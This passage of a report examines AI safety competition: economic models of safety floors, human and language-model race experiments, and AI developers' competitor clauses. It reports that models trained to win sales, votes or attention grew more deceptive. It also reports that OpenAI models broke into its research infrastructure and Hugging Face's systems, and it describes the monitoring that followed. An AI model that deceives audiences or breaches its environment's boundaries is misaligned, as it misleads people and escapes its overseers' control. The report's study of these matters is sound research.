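The downstream firm moves last. One more unit of safety earns it 1 and costs it twice the amount it has already added, so it adds 0.5 however much the provider added. The provider can predict this, so it knows that each unit it adds will raise the final level by one unit, and it also adds 0.5. The product's safety level reaches 1.0, and each firm earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

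Now a regulator requires the downstream firm to reach a safety level of at least 0.9, which is below the product's current level of 1.0. If the provider does nothing, the downstream firm has to do all the safety work itself. That costs it 0.81 out of its revenue of 0.90, and it stays in the market because earning 0.09 is better than earning nothing. The provider earns 0.90 without doing any work, which is more than the 0.75 it earned before the rule, so it stops contributing and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

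Any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect. With a lower floor, the provider would earn less than 0.75 by doing nothing, so it would keep working. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Rule | Provider's safety level | Final safety level | Provider earns | Downstream firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.9 on downstream firm | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
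| Floor of 1.1 on downstream firm | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.55 on provider | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Floors of 0.55 and 1.1 on both | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A stricter floor on the downstream firm alone makes the product safer, but the provider then does just enough to keep that firm in business and takes all the profit. With floors on both firms, safety rises by a tenth and both earn about 0.80.

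The firms could have chosen those same levels without a regulator, but neither could rely on the other to keep such an agreement. Once the provider has reached 0.55, the downstream firm earns 0.80 by stopping at 1.05 and 0.7975 by continuing to 1.1. It would therefore stop at 1.05, gaining 0.0025 and reducing the provider's payoff by twenty times that amount. Floors on both firms make the agreement binding. In this example, both firms' payoffs keep rising until the floors reach 1 and 2. At that point, each firm earns 1 and the product is twice as safe as it would be without a rule. Laufer and colleagues point out that companies may therefore ask for regulation, as in the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

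The fixed, equal split simplifies the paper's model, in which the firms bargain over the split after the regulator announces the rule and before either invests. A downstream firm that expected to earn only 0.09 might demand a larger share. Even so, the paper proves that for any split that gives both firms something, some weak floor lowers safety. In the paper's own example, customers pay 1 for each unit of safety and the firms choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. A floor of 0.49 then lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, and the provider takes about 88% of the revenue.

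Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern when they simulate products that differ in both performance and safety. In one simulation with three downstream firms, imposing the same safety floor on all three lowered safety for two of them.

### Why only one of the models backfires

Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler cost function in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its less direct treatment of competition and bargaining.

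One difference between the models is what happens without a rule if the provider cuts its safety work. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the downstream firm adds 0.5 regardless, so the final product gets worse and the provider loses revenue. The prospect of that loss keeps the provider working on safety. A floor removes this incentive by forcing the downstream firm to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms make up the shortfall even without a rule, because each unit of data costs them the same however much they add. A floor below the level they already want therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to cut its safety work.

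The models also differ in timing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms fix their shares before anyone invests, so a provider that invests nothing still gets its full share. In Tsoy's, the provider bargains over fees after it has done its safety work. If it leaves more of that work to its customers, its AI model is worth less to them and they pay a lower fee.

Which model fits better probably depends on the kind of failure. A bank can train its own chatbot not to give legal advice, which resembles Tsoy's case. Removing a dangerous ability that the provider left in the model would be much harder, and the backfiring result is more worrying in that case. Tsoy's order of events also seems closer to the usual practice of setting a price once a model exists. But a provider earns a higher fee for safety work only if its customers can judge that work. Otherwise, Akerlof's problem arises again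 between the provider and the bank.

### Catastrophes, cheating and rival providers

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. A downstream firm cannot lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, the prospect of a larger one gives it no further reason to spend on safety. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, firms earn money from safety only to the extent that customers will pay for it. A firm could have good commercial reasons to prevent bad legal advice and still take part in a dangerous race.

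Both models also assume that firms obey the rules. If the floor of 0.9 applied only to the downstream firm, that firm would earn 0.25 by ignoring it and 0.09 by obeying it. A regulator that caught half of all violations would need a fine above 0.32 to make obeying more profitable. If the provider did nothing because it expected the downstream firm to obey the rule, and that firm then broke it, the product's safety would be 0.5, half of what it would be without regulation.

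With floors on both firms, the downstream firm gains almost nothing by ignoring its floor, but the provider would gain about 0.30 by ignoring its own while the downstream firm complied. The regulator would then have to watch the provider most closely, which may be easier than watching downstream firms because there are far fewer providers.

Neither main model includes rival providers, though Tsoy sketches how to add them. If switching is costly, competition lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged. The threat of a new provider also lowers fees. With flat fees and equal bargaining power, a provider facing an equally careful potential entrant would need more than two customers to make a profit. Downstream firms that use an open-weight model must do all the extra safety work themselves. In the example with ten firms, they would still reach a safety level of 10, but safety would fall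 if the provider had been supplying more than they would choose on their own.

In these sketches, all providers face the same rules. In the market-entry model, providers face unequal constraints, but customers do not pay for safety. None of these models therefore shows whether a bank that bears the cost of accidents would leave a regulated provider for a cheaper, exempt one.

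## Experiments with people and language models in competition

Researchers use formal models to work out what firms would do if they understood their situation and acted on it. Experiments can show what real people choose in a similar situation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment that most closely resembles the AI races described earlier. They paired strangers online and told each to act for a company racing for technological supremacy.

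### A race for two pounds

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

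The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk. Only the winner faced this risk, and a setback harmed nobody else. Both players in a pair had the same maximum, so the experiment tests whether rivals push each other to be careless under equal rules.

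The table gives average earnings in points, by the paper's formulas, for players who never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, constant recklessness is worthwhile whatever the rival does. When it is 60% or 90%, a player facing a safe rival does poorly by always being reckless but very well by being a little reckless. In a nine-round race, a player who is unsafe once beats an always-safe rival by half a step. Even at the 90% maximum, that player has only a 10% risk of a setback and earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a player wins by being slightly less safe than the rival.

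### People copied their rivals

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's taste for gambling to affect how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. Their taste for gambling, measured before the race by their choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played.

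The researchers added the 10% group after the first results differed from their predictions. That group was unsafe 64.0% of the time, a difference that is barely statistically significant. People therefore responded slightly to risk, but far less than the payoffs would justify.

The main findings come from a further analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. After a rival's unsafe choice, people were more likely to make one themselves, with the odds multiplied by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607). A player who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 65% of the time. These figures apply to players who had been safe in the previous round, and the estimate is higher for players who had just been unsafe.

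The evidence that falling behind made people choose unsafely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates have leaders slightly more likely than laggards to make an unsafe choice.

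These results are exploratory, because the researchers chose the analyses after seeing how people had played. Among the many possible patterns in a dataset, some will look significant by chance. If someone tests 20 relationships that do not exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 5% threshold. The copying result has a p-value of 0.002, so it would still be significant after a strict correction for 20 tests, but the result for falling behind would not be significant after a correction for two.

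Other evidence also supports copying, since people in many repeated games return the treatment they receive. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The preregistered type of analysis gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, which lowers the coefficient to 0.282, narrowly missing significance. The researchers also did not control what each rival did, so they describe the result as an association and not as proof that one player's choice caused the other's. An exploratory finding like this is a good reason to repeat the experiment with the new hypothesis preregistered.

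If the copying is real, it is directly relevant to whether a stricter firm would relax its safety standards. Participants followed a careless rival without first losing the race or falling behind.

### Does competition itself make people behave worse?

Every participant in that race had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Experiments on markets and morals include that comparison. In the best known, reported in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), people chose between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less.

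Other participants bargained in pairs. The seller held the mouse, and both seller and buyer profited if they agreed on a trade, which killed it. According to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013), 72% were willing to trade. With seven buyers and nine sellers in one market, the figure was 76%, and the average price fell to €5.10. A press release carried by the German science service idw mentions a familiar excuse among traders, that if they don't buy or sell, someone else will. Falk calls this logic a general property of markets. The players in Tan's race model reason similarly about a rival's AI.

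*Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2014) argues that the results support the opposite conclusion. It describes the pairs as essentially bargaining over how to divide the money, rather than trading in a market. The figure also rose from 46% to 72% without any competition among sellers, and adding that competition raised it by only four more percentage points.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested the general claim on a much larger scale. They asked independent research teams to design an online experiment with two conditions, one with competition and one without. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people among 45 of the designs. In one design, participants earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving. Those in the competitive condition earned another £0.70 if they reported more than a rival, which gave them an extra reason to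 lie.

Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was −0.085 or −0.086 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis, and researchers usually call even an effect of 0.2 small. A random person in the competition condition would behave worse than a random person in the other condition about 52% of the time.

Results varied between designs by more than chance can explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. They expect the result of a single new design to fall between −0.477 and 0.308. In Falk and Szech's experiment, moving from individual choice to a pair had an effect of about −0.6 by a standard conversion, which is outside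 that range. Their experiment was smaller and took place in person, which may account for some of the gap.

In 26 of the 45 designs, bad behaviour helped a person win. These designs are the most relevant to AI firms, because lax safety standards are supposed to help a developer in the same way. Huber and colleagues found no clear sign that competition did more damage in these designs than in the rest, though 45 designs are too few to rule this out.

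### When buyers can choose the harmless product

In the laboratory market in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013), customers could reward sellers for being safe, which nobody can do in a race. Sellers offered either a product that harmed someone outside the trade or a harmless one that cost more to make. Buyers gained nothing for themselves from choosing the harmless product.

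Careful sellers were not driven out of the market, because many buyers were willing to pay more for a product without harmful side effects. In an interview with the University of Zurich, Bartling said this product had a market share of nearly 50% in Switzerland. Its share was lower in China, but rose to nearly 50% there when participants discussed the side effects with one another before trading.

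More competition among sellers generally did not reduce responsible behaviour, and neither did giving buyers less information. The second result is surprising because Akerlof argued that quality disappears when buyers cannot see it. It gives some reason to think that buyers can remain concerned for others even when their knowledge is imperfect. However, people behaved slightly less responsibly in the market than when they decided alone. The small average effect in Huber and colleagues' experiments was in the same direction.

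Buyers in this market could understand the harm because it was simple. But a hospital choosing between two chatbots has no label showing which one is more likely to help a stranger make a weapon.

### How far a volunteer resembles a firm

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or people who complete online tasks for small payments. The prize in the AI race was £2, on top of a fixed £2 for taking part. In the 60% group, staying safe against an always-unsafe rival cost a player an average of 22 points, or 44 pence. The weak response to risk is therefore the result least likely to carry over to companies, which have far more to lose and employ people to calculate it. Larger stakes would also make winning more attractive, so it is hard to say whether firms would act more or less safely overall.

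Two pounds also means different things to different people. South Africans made up 44% of the participants whose decisions Fernández Domingos and Han analysed.

Unlike a volunteer, a company also makes decisions through managers, lawyers and a board, who may restrain one another or each assume that someone else is responsible. It can negotiate with its rivals in public, and customers and courts will remember what it did. The players in the race were anonymous, could not talk and met only once. These differences probably make cooperation easier for firms.

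The small average effect in Huber and colleagues' experiments is weak reassurance about an industry with a few large winners, because a market gives more business to whoever wins. In the AI race experiment, winners tended to take unsafe steps more often than losers, as one would expect when unsafe steps move players further. If carelessness gives AI developers a similar advantage, the most careless could come to serve most customers even if competition hardly changes how the typical firm behaves.

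These experiments are most useful for checking whether a mechanism exists. They give good reason to believe that some people follow a careless rival's example and that some buyers will pay to protect a stranger, but they cannot show what share of firms or buyers in an industry would do the same.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with language models as the players. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors and supplied the human results for comparison. Each model played against a copy of itself at all three levels of maximum risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

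| Player | Developer | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | OpenAI | 54% |
| People | – | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Google | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Google | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Google | 83% |

The averages don't show how differently the models responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision at a maximum risk of 10% and in almost none at 90%. Its overall rate of 33% implies that it was also almost always safe at 60%. According to the earnings table above, this pattern gives two players their highest combined earnings. Gemini-3-Flash also responded strongly to the risk, going from 100% unsafe at the lowest level to 54% at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% at every level.

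People's behavior varied much more than any model's. At every level of risk, some participants almost always played safely and others almost never did, whereas each model kept to a fairly narrow range. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play. People produced all 11, but three cautious patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games. If several companies relied on the same model for advice about a race, they might all make the same choice where a group of human executives would have disagreed.

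Most language models did not copy their rivals as people did. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next choice, with 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model. That share was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind.

Pham and colleagues also tried groups of three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models.

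| Players in the race | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew. But payoffs and prompt length also changed with group size, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, so these results cannot settle whether more competitors mean more danger, a point on which the race models differ. In the larger groups, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano played much the same in every position.

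Pham and colleagues included a sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive, and varied it across six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. This sentence mattered more than the size of the group or a player's position. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a measured taste for risk made almost no difference. A language model's rate of unsafe play in such a game therefore reflects its instructions at least as much as the model itself, and a company that used a model to plan its strategy would choose those instructions.

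It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. The stronger models may do much better. Pham and colleagues call all their findings exploratory. Most of the seven models are small, cheap versions, although the paper's title refers to frontier models.

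### Training a model to win customers

In the race, a language model takes the place of an executive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead studied the model as the product. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win sales, votes or attention, then checked whether the models had become less honest.

For the sales task, a model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personal histories, who each commented on the pitches and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. The election task used candidates' biographies, and the social media task used news articles. In all three tasks, El and Zou prompted the model to stay truthful.

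El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items and had GPT-4o check every message for falsehoods. The table gives the results for the training method that used the customers' comments. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
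| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six cases. One pitch for a watch case promised soft silicone, though the description mentioned no material. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. The trained models also wrote more populist campaign messages and encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often.

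The paper's summary makes the link between competitive success and deception look stronger than the data show. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training runs. The run with the larger sales gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise amounts to about 27 misleading pitches in 1,024 instead of 23, which could easily be chance. The increase in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much less likely to be chance. However, Llama gained readers on the same task while becoming more accurate.

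El and Zou repeated all their experiments with simulated audiences described only by age, income and similar facts. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose again on average. Election falsehoods did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

The sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Neither they nor the simulated customers received the product, so none of them found out that it was not silicone, and the training did not penalise false claims. The experiment therefore represents the worst case in Akerlof's market, where sellers face no penalty for deceiving buyers. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might penalise made-up claims.

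They did not test how much a stricter competitor would lose by removing the false pitches, but their figures imply an upper limit. The checker found misrepresentation in 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches. Even if each of those pitches had won every customer, and would have won none without the false claim, removing them would have reduced the 5.9-point gain by at most 2.6 points. Most of the improvement in sales must have come from pitches that passed the check, so an honest firm could apparently have kept most of the advantage, although some of these pitches may have relied on vague exaggeration that the checker did not count.

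El and Zou also encountered unequal safety standards in their own work. OpenAI's service rejected their attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task because the company does not allow such training on election content. It had no comparable rule for sales or social media. Qwen and Llama are open-weight, so no provider could stop El and Zou from training them on all three tasks.

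## How AI companies have changed their own safety rules

Many volunteers in the AI race experiment copied a careless rival. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe when they might do the same. These rules are better evidence of what companies promise than of what they do, since a company with strict rules may not follow them any more closely than a company with weak ones.

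Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to rivals' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Some of these references are indirect. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools, which might include other models. Meta counts a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model. Read literally, this rule excludes any second model with the same dangerous ability, because the first could do the same harm.

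### From an emergency exception to a general rule

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each changed what they say about rivals at least once.

| Date | Developer | What the framework says about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Nothing |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Nothing |
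| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | The February line is gone, but security may be weaker if similar public models have weaker security |
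| February 2026 | Anthropic | It promises to delay a very capable model only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are also careful |

OpenAI's competitor clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but it has the strictest conditions. OpenAI says it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed before adjusting its safety rules, and would announce any adjustment. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

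The last condition matters because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to the bottom, a team wins by being slightly less safe than the team ahead of it. A firm that obeys OpenAI's condition can lower its safety almost to the level of a careless rival, but not below it. If three firms have safety levels of 8, 6 and 2 out of 10, the first two could still fall almost to 2, but the third would have no new reason to go lower.

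Google DeepMind's deletion was a limited change, because the same September version still describes some safeguards as effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

Anthropic revised its policy four more times between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

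OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. Under this framework, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, even if rivals are laxer. The competitor clause in its voluntary framework may therefore give OpenAI less freedom than the wording suggests, although the company itself decides what level of risk is acceptable.

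### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Anthropic's original policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of dangerous capability. The company said at the time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

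Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and split that commitment in two. One part is what Anthropic expects to do whatever its rivals do. It will keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they already were, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It will also publish a list of safety goals and grade itself on them, though the goals are "not hard commitments".

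The other part of Anthropic's policy is a set of recommendations for the whole industry, including that developers of the most dangerous models should be able to argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is low. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The only remaining promise to delay is in the appendix on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
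|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
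| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI.

The first two promises resemble results from the formal models. A leader far ahead of its rivals can be careful without losing its lead, and firms in the pacing model hold back as long as the others do. But the appendix contains no promise for a close race against a careless rival, where the race models predict the deepest cuts in safety.

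Anthropic may then go ahead if it judges the benefits to be worth the risk. If its case depends largely on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and safety officer. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its rivals' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

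The revision also leaves Anthropic free to continue when it is unsure about its rivals. Uncertainty was previously a reason to wait, because under the 2025 text the company kept its safeguards unless it concluded that another developer lacked equivalent ones. Under the new text, it is bound to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, or clear evidence that they are far behind. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and says it will use its best judgment.

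Anthropic's main reason for relaxing its promise is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful firms would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", and the July version repeats those words. By its own account, Anthropic made the change because of what it expected rivals to do, before any of them had forced it to choose.

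In April, Anthropic added a sentence to its safety rules clarifying that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. That freedom is useful if one trusts the company's judgment. But a rival deciding whether to hold back, like the firms in the pacing model, would learn much more from a promise to pause.

### Does matching a laxer rival add any risk?

The competitor clauses are based on the following argument. Suppose firms A and B have models equally able to help someone build a weapon, but only A's has safeguards. If anyone A turns away can go straight to B, A's safeguards prevent nothing. Anthropic's 2025 policy described the added risk from lowering its safeguards in such a case as "small".

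Williams and colleagues find the argument intuitive but doubt its conditions, which are that attackers know about B's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 100 would-be attackers know only A's model. A's safeguards stop those 30, so removing the safeguards would raise the number who get help from 70 to 100. An attacker could also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

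The argument does not work at all for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide, because a large firm that copies a small rival can do far more damage than the rival did. Suppose company A has 9 million users and company B has 1 million, and that a careful chatbot seriously harms one user in a million while a careless one harms ten. While only B is careless, A's chatbot harms 9 people and B's harms 10. If A becomes as careless as B, its chatbot harms 90, and the total rises from 19 to 100.

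It also doesn't work well for models that might escape human control. If one carelessly developed model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second could roughly double the danger. Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might also make each other worse.

Developers also have trouble seeing what their rivals do. To use a competitor clause properly, a firm has to judge how capable a rival's model is, how strong the rival's safeguards are, and what effect weakening its own safeguards would have. Capability is hard to judge even in a firm's own model. Anthropic applied stricter protection to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, although it had not yet established whether the model had passed the threshold for it. Firms have less information about their rivals' systems. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that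 the developers of 25 of 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) disclosed no internal safety results, and that 23 provided no data from outside testing.

A firm that underestimates a rival's safeguards may lower its own. The rival might then respond to that real reduction, so that two careful firms become less careful because of one firm's mistake. Overestimates do not offset this effect, because a firm that overestimates a rival's safeguards only keeps its own in place.

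Small reductions in safeguards can also add up. If six firms each make one change that raises total risk by 5%, and each considers that acceptable, total risk rises by 34%. After four such rounds, it is more than three times its starting level, although no single change raised it by more than 5%. Williams and colleagues compare this to the frog that does not notice the water heating. They also fear a faster version, in which one firm's defection leads all the others to lower their safeguards at once.

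Using a competitor clause might also be legally risky. A firm that has acknowledged a danger and protected people from it cannot easily call the danger unforeseeable after removing the protection. Some courts have held several asbestos companies liable for the same worker's illness, even though precautions by any one company alone would not have prevented it.

These objections show that a lone careful firm's safeguards usually prevent some harm, though not that they make the world safe. A firm therefore needs a stronger reason to drop them than a rival's carelessness. Anthropic's newer argument, that a firm which pauses loses its influence, might be such a reason. But it depends on what the firm does with that influence, which is much harder to check than a safeguard.

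### What the critics said

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited it with saying so openly before it had to break one. He also approved of another commentator's summary that Anthropic had "stopped pretending to have red lines at which they will unilaterally pause". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

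Supporters of the change reply that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy if others did not follow. The policy's earlier versions partly support this. The broad competitor clause had been in the policy since October 2024, well before the rewrite. But the 2023 version had only the emergency exception, so it was reasonable for readers to take that version as a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did.

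Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, holds AI developers partly responsible for the race between them. He told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that they had spent years stalling regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law. Anthropic now says that outside oversight of all frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

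*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. Hermle and Leicht argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced returns, even at a company that began with safety as its aim.

### The July 2026 review

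Other companies besides Anthropic have also weakened their safety commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on the third-party safety index that the earlier grades came from. For the index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

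Four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, but only "some" of them cited conditions about competitors, so not all four can be counted as having relaxed their rules because of a rival. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest grade, a B−, but urged the company to reverse its change.

Eight of the companies had also received grades in the winter 2025 edition. Since then, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen, Meta's had risen and the other three had stayed the same. OpenAI fell only from C+ to C, while xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. The gap between strict and lax firms mostly widened, which is evidence against the idea that strict firms are lowering their standards to match lax ones. The evidence is weak because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use between the editions, and these could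 lower a company's grade even if its behaviour had not changed.

According to the review, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of pausing, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify, and neither has offered to go first. In the pacing model, two firms with these preferences can either hold back together or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

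### Shorter tests and stricter rules

Changes in how companies test their models are harder to follow than changes in their written rules. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's April 2025 framework came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before it does so widely, "rather than after".

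Anthropic (2026) gives an unusually precise account of its own lapses in a log of its policy changes. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying this would avoid rushed and poorer tests. The delay was trivial, but the new rule doubles the time allowed between tests of a technology that changes quickly.

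Companies have also made their rules stricter. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 came with lasting changes. Its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work the company considered most dangerous, now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, use tools. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

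In September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with a critical level of cyber ability, which requires stronger safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

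OpenAI did all this without waiting for its rivals. One likely reason is that its models had broken into parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. In models of AI races, all firms share the harm from a disaster, but an accident that damages the firm responsible gives that firm a reason to be careful even if its rivals are not.

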